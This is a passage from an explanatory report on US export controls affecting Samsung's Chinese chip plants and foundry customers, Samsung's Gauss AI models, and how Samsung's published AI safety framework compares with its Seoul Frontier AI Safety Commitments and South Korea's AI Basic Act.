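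That lasted less than two years. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced it would withdraw VEU status from Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese plants, with effect from 31 December. The bureau said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. At the end of December the US government gave both companies a yearly licence for 2026, according to Reuters.

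A yearly licence is much less useful than VEU status, even if the government always renews it. Manufacturers order complex tools many months in advance, and a production line needs a steady supply of spare parts. Samsung has to forecast what it will need without knowing whether officials will approve it the next year. If they refused, the plant could keep running at first, but its machines would get harder to maintain and its products would fall behind competitors' products.

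The ban on upgrades is the more damaging condition because NAND makers cut costs by adding layers. Samsung is reportedly upgrading anyway. It plans to raise output of its ninth-generation NAND at the second Xi'an plant from about 10,000 wafers a month to about 50,000, according to 界面's *三星电子据悉拟扩大西安工厂先进NAND闪存产能，供应AI数据中心* (2026). The chips are for solid-state drives in AI data centres and have more than twice the 128 layers at which the equipment controls begin.

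It isn't clear how Samsung reconciles this plan with the American position. อินโฟเควสท์'s *Samsung-SK Hynix เร่งอัปเกรดโรงงานในจีน* (2026), an October report, still describes yearly licensing as a constraint on Samsung's and SK Hynix's upgrades. The Commerce Department may have been more flexible in private than in public. Samsung may also have bought some of the tools while it had VEU status, or found suppliers outside the United States. It does seem to be in a hurry. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026) reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027 as access to Western tools became less predictable.

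SK hynix's experience suggests that permission is not automatic. It asked to install more tools in an empty part of its NAND plant in Dalian, and by early November the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the request, according to 이 (2026), in *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향*. Samsung reportedly wants to upgrade existing lines instead, which may be easier to defend as keeping a plant competitive. But BIS said in 2025 that it did not intend to license either kind of project. Samsung's CHIPS Act award separately limits its expansion in China.

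The 2026 licence runs out at the end of December, and it is unclear whether Samsung has one for 2027 or what upgrades it would allow. Congress could also make non-American tools harder to get. The proposed MATCH Act would have the United States press allies to restrict exports and servicing of chipmaking equipment to China. Germany, France and several other EU countries backed Dutch opposition to the bill on 30 November, according to *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발* (이, 2026). The effect on Samsung would depend largely on whether the final law exempted foreign-owned plants.

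### The foundry's Chinese customers

Samsung's foundry faces a different problem, which is proving that a customer's chip is not an AI processor. Under rules from January 2025, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled data-centre processor unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption covers phone processors and many other chips not meant for data centres, so the ways to overcome it are important.

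*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that until November 2026 there were three ways to clear a chip under the export rules. The chip's designer could hold approved or authorised status with the US government. The foundry could verify the chip itself. Or a US-approved packaging company could package the chip and confirm that it had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. Samsung is one of the 24 approved packagers.

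BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, stops Samsung from relying on its own check or an approved packager's count when a chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is based in China or another country of concern. The same applies to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Samsung needs a licence unless these designers have approved or authorised status.

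The change closes off a way for Chinese companies to order advanced chips through subsidiaries in third countries. It also applies to a Chinese phone-chip designer that has not done this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced computing, so sending the chip to another country first would not take it outside US law. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule, but companies must comply in the meantime.

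Samsung reacted at once. On 19 November the Financial Times reported that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they were pausing shipments of certain processors while they sought US licences. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) says the newspaper named Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as Samsung customers. The pause does not cover every chip for these companies, and its scale is unconfirmed. *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이, 2026) says the newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter.

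Samsung made the first Kunlun processor for Baidu, an old customer, on a 14 nm process and packaged it with HBM, so US controls now affect both Baidu's memory and its manufacturing. Consumer phone chips may be easier to supply. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license them, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production.

### Lost sales and delayed chips

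The memory ban cost Samsung the most in 2025, when it had HBM to sell and too few customers outside China. By late 2026 Samsung had already sold its 2027 output, so it could supply China only by taking HBM from another buyer. The ban still holds down Samsung's prices by keeping Chinese buyers from bidding, and it would hurt Samsung badly if American demand for AI chips fell.

The foundry has less protection, but its entire sales in the second quarter of 2026 equalled only about 4% of Samsung's operating profit in the following quarter. Even a long pause in Chinese orders would therefore barely affect the group's results, though it could matter a lot to the foundry itself, which analysts think is losing money. In July 2025, Samsung had already partly blamed a slump in profit on US restrictions on AI chips for China and the resulting write-downs of unsold stock. BIS released the new rule only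 days before it took effect, and customers may also remember how little warning they had.

In China, the foundry rule makes an existing shortage worse. Technology companies there already faced record memory prices and limited capacity at local manufacturers such as SMIC, according to 信報's *台積電和三星據報暫停出口部分晶片至中國*. A designer that loses access to Samsung can't quickly move its order to SMIC, because it would have to redesign the chip and then wait for production capacity.

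The longer-term objection to the controls is that they give Chinese suppliers a protected market. A Chinese AI chip designer that can't buy Samsung's HBM has reason to pay for a worse domestic version and help its maker improve it. The obvious beneficiary is CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which in late 2025 was reportedly sending customers HBM3 samples and planning mass production for 2026. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next AI processors would use HBM of its own design. YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker, could also benefit if Samsung can't keep its Xi'an factory up to date.

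BIS tried to prevent this in the rule that banned the sales, by changing which DRAM factories count as advanced and so face tighter limits on American equipment. A factory now counts as advanced if its chips hold more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, measured over the footprint of the whole stack. A single 16-gigabit die of 67 mm² has a density of 0.24, which is below the threshold, but a stack of eight has a density of 1.9. A manufacturer can therefore make fairly modern ordinary DRAM without crossing the threshold, but it can't make HBM.

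CXMT's current HBM output is hard to establish. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. That forecast is more than a year old, and actual output may have been higher or lower. Counterpoint attributes essentially all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which suggests that Chinese production was still small or sold cheaply, or that much of it wasn't counted.

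The 879,000 American processors that BIS has approved for China would contain about 5.3 million stacks of HBM if each had six, as the H200 does. Even two million stacks would be less than half that. The ban has probably delayed China's own AI processors, since domestic HBM was still scarce two years after the ban began. Its effect on the total computing power available to Chinese AI companies now depends more on how many of the approved processors arrive.

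## What AI models does Samsung build, and has it kept its Seoul promises?

Samsung builds a family of generative models called Gauss, mainly for its own staff and for features on its phones and appliances. None of them appears to be near the frontier, and much of the AI on a Galaxy phone comes from Google. In Seoul in May 2024, Samsung nevertheless signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about severe risks from the most advanced models. It published a safety framework by the deadline, but the framework has no threshold for intolerable risk and no rule for stopping, which were the core of its commitments.

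### Gauss, from 2023 to the latest test code

Samsung unveiled Gauss in November 2023, after some of its divisions banned ChatGPT that year over security concerns, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung unveils generative AI model 'Gauss'*. The first generation had three models. Gauss Language drafted emails, summarised documents and translated text. Gauss Code ran code.i, an assistant for Samsung's programmers. Gauss Image made and edited pictures. Samsung was using the models to make employees more productive and planned to put them in products later (Samsung, 2023).

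Gauss2 followed in November 2024 and handled text, code and images in one model. It came in three sizes:

- Compact, a small model that runs on the device itself.
- Balanced, a medium-sized cloud model for jobs such as writing text and code.
- Supreme, a large cloud model aimed mostly at office work. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which only the parts of the network best suited to a query do any work, so a bigger model needs less computation per answer.

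Samsung (2024) claimed that Balanced and Supreme matched or beat the leading open-source models at coding and at answering in several languages, and ran 1.5 to 3 times faster. It made no such claim about the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were the strongest at the time.

Gauss seems to have caught on inside the company. About 60% of the software developers in the phone and appliance division were using code.i by then, and monthly use had quadrupled in a year. Other staff used a chat service, Gauss Portal, for summaries, translation and email, and call centres used Gauss to sort and summarise customer calls. In a strategy article that December, Samsung said its own model helped it keep sensitive information secure and tune the model to its work. It had trained the coding assistant on its own code and processes. That is a sensible reason to build a model that isn't the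 best in the world, since Samsung may never give a stronger outside model access to its code.

By late 2025, Samsung's Gauss models included Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash, according to *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (Shaik, 2025). Samsung had used them to make a drag-and-drop tool for building AI agents, and Gauss also reportedly powered Sirius, an internal search service that reads tables and images as well as text.

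The newest evidence dates from November 2026, when the website SammyGuru found the names of unannounced models in apps for One UI 9.5, the next version of Samsung's phone interface. TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) lists Gauss 4 E2B, Gauss 3.8 3B, GaussA 26B-A4B and several builds of GaussA 30B. By the usual naming conventions, "E2B" means about 2 billion effective parameters, and "26B-A4B" means 26 billion parameters with 4 billion active at a time. Google uses both labels for models in its open Gemma 4 family, so Samsung may have adapted Google's models instead of training its own from scratch, but the names alone are not enough to tell.

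One of the apps checks whether a Gauss model file is on the phone, which suggests Gauss 4 can run there without a server. But the names appear in hidden test menus, and Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) cautions that code in a beta doesn't mean a tool is ready for users.

Samsung's announcements of Gauss and Gauss2 omit the models' parameter counts, training data and training computing power. They also omit any results from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders therefore have to judge Gauss by its uses and by minor details such as the model names.

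### Other companies' models on Samsung's devices

Galaxy AI is Samsung's brand for AI features on its phones, tablets and other devices, and it has always mixed Samsung's models with other companies'. When it launched on the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, Google's Gemini Pro wrote the summaries in Samsung's notes, voice recorder and keyboard apps, and Google's Imagen 2 filled in the gaps when users moved or removed objects in photos. Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen, is also Google's. Samsung's own image model makes phone wallpapers that change with the time and weather.

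Samsung has also used Gemini beyond phones, to improve the food recognition in its kitchen appliances (Samsung, 2025). Android Authority found code in a leaked build of One UI 8.5 that offered a choice of Gemini, Perplexity or Gauss for answering questions from the home screen. In the One UI 9.5 code, a settings screen for Samsung's agent software lists Claude, GPT and Gemini models beside Gauss. SammyGuru suggests that Samsung's engineers use the screen to compare the models, because it requires a permission that only the company's own system apps have.

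Farooqui (2026) reports in *Galaxy AI will be available on 800 million devices* that Samsung expects to reach that number by the end of 2026. The figure measures Samsung's reach as a distributor and reveals little about Gauss.

### Is any Samsung model near the frontier?

Samsung almost certainly doesn't have a frontier model. If the names in the test code mean what they usually mean, the largest Gauss model there has 30 billion parameters. One build is labelled FP8, a format that stores each parameter in one byte, so it would take up about 30 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a single Nvidia H100. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and Samsung may have a larger model that it hasn't shown. But a company with a frontier model would normally advertise it. Asked in July 2026 how they would compete with Google and OpenAI, Samsung's executives instead defined leadership in AI by the company's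 ecosystem of products, not by having the strongest model, according to GenK's *Samsung định nghĩa vai trò dẫn dắt AI* (2026).

Samsung also does original research outside the Gauss line. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of its Montreal laboratory, published *Less is More*, which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. It has only 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. The network drafts an answer, then repeatedly updates a scratchpad and corrects the draft. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of grid puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% and 5%. The result was striking for such a small network, but the model only solves the kinds of puzzle it has trained on and can't hold a conversation or write a program. General-purpose models have since far exceeded its scores.

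### Two Seoul texts, one day apart

Samsung joined two easily confused agreements at the time of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names Samsung Electronics among the first 16 signatories. The next day, 14 companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event. Samsung, Naver, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic and Cohere signed both.

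The Business Pledge is the softer of the two. Its signatories promised to develop AI responsibly, share its benefits, identify AI-generated content with measures such as watermarks, and share good practice on safety frameworks, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* also lists a promise to work more closely with AI safety institutes. Neither account mentions risk thresholds or a promise to halt.

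The Frontier Commitments are much more specific. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, required each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Companies had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They also had to describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

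The Seoul commitments apply to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Samsung's best defence is to argue that its models fall outside this definition.

### What Samsung published

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance. It has two main processes. In the first, staff check data quality and privacy and document each dataset and model in records called data cards and model cards. In the second, they test each model against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and carry out red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

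The testing runs in four phases. Developers and reviewers first decide which threats to consider. They then choose benchmarks and comparison models and design the attacks. The testers run the attacks in an isolated environment, partly by hand and partly automatically, and send interim reports to the developers. After the final report, the developers choose a fix and the evaluation team plans another test to check it. Samsung's AI Strategy Team manages the process.

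This is a reasonable quality-control procedure for consumer products. The table compares it with the Frontier Commitments.

| What the signatories promised | What Samsung's framework contains | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Samsung announced it around the summit | Yes |
| Focus on severe risks | Privacy, reliability, malicious attacks, toxicity, bias | No |
| Assess risks throughout a model's life | Benchmarks, red teaming and periodic evaluation | Yes, for ordinary product risks |
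| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | None | No |
| Explain how mitigations keep risk below the thresholds | Retraining or choosing a safer model, with no threshold to meet | In small part |
| Say what happens at a threshold, including not developing or deploying | A fix and a new test, but no condition for halting | No |
| Assign roles and resources | An operating team under the AI Strategy Team | In outline |
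| Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk | No outside evaluators | No |

The closest Samsung's framework comes to a stopping rule is the option of selecting "a more safe model to deploy". That could keep a bad model off the market, but Samsung doesn't specify what result would require it. Nothing in the framework prevents a developer from releasing a model despite a poor score.

*Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a Samsung web page last updated in June 2026, describes part of how the company oversees AI. An AI Governance Council brings together the AI Strategy Team, the research arm and the compliance team, and takes important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung's safety checks, including those by its AI Red Team, cover misuse, leaks of personal information and "dangerous information", among other risks. Samsung doesn't define "dangerous information",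 but it might include instructions for making weapons. The company therefore has people who could enforce a threshold if it adopted one.

On the page, Samsung describes the framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge and doesn't mention the Frontier Commitments. Publishing a framework does fit the pledge, since it is one way to share good practice, but the promise to publish by the Paris summit comes from the Frontier Commitments. Samsung may have mixed up the two texts, or it may have decided that the stricter one doesn't apply to it. A reader of the page would not learn that Samsung had promised to set limits on severe risks.

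### How outsiders class the framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the policies that followed the Seoul summit. A December 2025 version includes twelve published company policies and six signatories that had published nothing. Samsung is in neither group. METR notes separately that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung has published an "on-device" framework.

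SaferAI, another non-profit, graded the same twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. It did not score Samsung's framework or list Samsung among the six companies that had failed to publish one. The results make Samsung's failings look less exceptional, because none of the twelve companies reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Unlike Samsung, though, all twelve had attempted a policy on catastrophic risk.

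The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged just after the Paris summit that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and no company scored above a B-. Its announcement doesn't give Samsung's grade. METR later counted six of the original 16 without a framework for severe risks, if Samsung and IBM are included. Samsung may therefore have received an F, but this is a guess.

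Naver, the South Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA X models, is the most useful comparison. Like Samsung, it signed the same two texts and isn't usually counted among the frontier developers. Its framework, published in June 2024, addresses loss of control and misuse. Naver committed to evaluating its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Depending on the intended use and the need for safeguards, it may release a system, restrict it to authorised users, hold it back until it is safer, or not deploy it at all. SaferAI rated the framework poorly, at only 10%, but it shows that a Korean company of modest standing in AI could write down conditions for withholding a system.

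### Does a company without a frontier model owe anything?

Samsung could argue that it has broken no promise, because every reference to models or systems in the Commitments means frontier ones. If Gauss doesn't match the most advanced models, Samsung has nothing to set thresholds for, and a document about biological weapons would be odd for a 2-billion-parameter model that summarises notes. On this view, Samsung did more than it had to by publishing a framework for the models it has. The argument has some merit, since safety staff at a phone company probably prevent more harm by looking for privacy leaks than by drafting rules for models with superhuman hacking abilities, which the company isn't building.

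But such a strict reading would have excused many of the 16 signatories on the day they signed, because only a few companies at any moment have a model that equals the most advanced. Samsung also knew what kind of models it had when it signed. The signatories promised to publish a framework on severe risks by a fixed date, and the text makes no exception for companies that had no frontier model by then.

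Samsung could easily have written a suitable one-page framework. It could have stated that none of its models is at the frontier, named the capabilities or the amount of training that would change this, and promised to set thresholds before reaching that point. METR has even published a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI. A framework like this would have helped outsiders notice if Samsung's position changed.

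Another problem with the defence is that the Commitments cover "systems" as well as models, and Samsung builds products around other companies' frontier models. Google's safety policy can deal with Gemini's capabilities, but Samsung decides what access an agent on a Galaxy phone gets when it reads messages or acts in other apps. Whether such an agent counts as Samsung's own frontier system is debatable, and Samsung's framework doesn't address the question.

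On balance, Samsung kept the Business Pledge insofar as it published a framework, and it met the deadline in the Frontier Commitments but not their substance. The breach has probably done little harm so far because the models are small, but it makes Samsung's signature weaker evidence of what the company would do with a more powerful model.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, now covers some of the same subjects as the Seoul commitments. It took effect on 22 January 2026. OpenAI (2025) describes the Act's aims as improving the country's competitiveness while keeping public trust. The Act requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to report the results to the science ministry.

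The government's decree applies these duties only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose broad and serious risks to life, safety or basic rights. Gauss is probably far below the computation threshold. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. For a 30-billion-parameter model and a hypothetical 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴, about 3.6% of the threshold.

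The Act does bind Samsung in other ways. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output, which directly affects Galaxy AI. They also have extra duties for "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and hiring. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

Even if a Samsung model were above the threshold, the Act would not make the Seoul promises legally binding. It requires developers to manage risks and report to the ministry, but does not require them to publish the level of risk they consider intolerable or to commit in advance to abandoning a model that exceeds that level.
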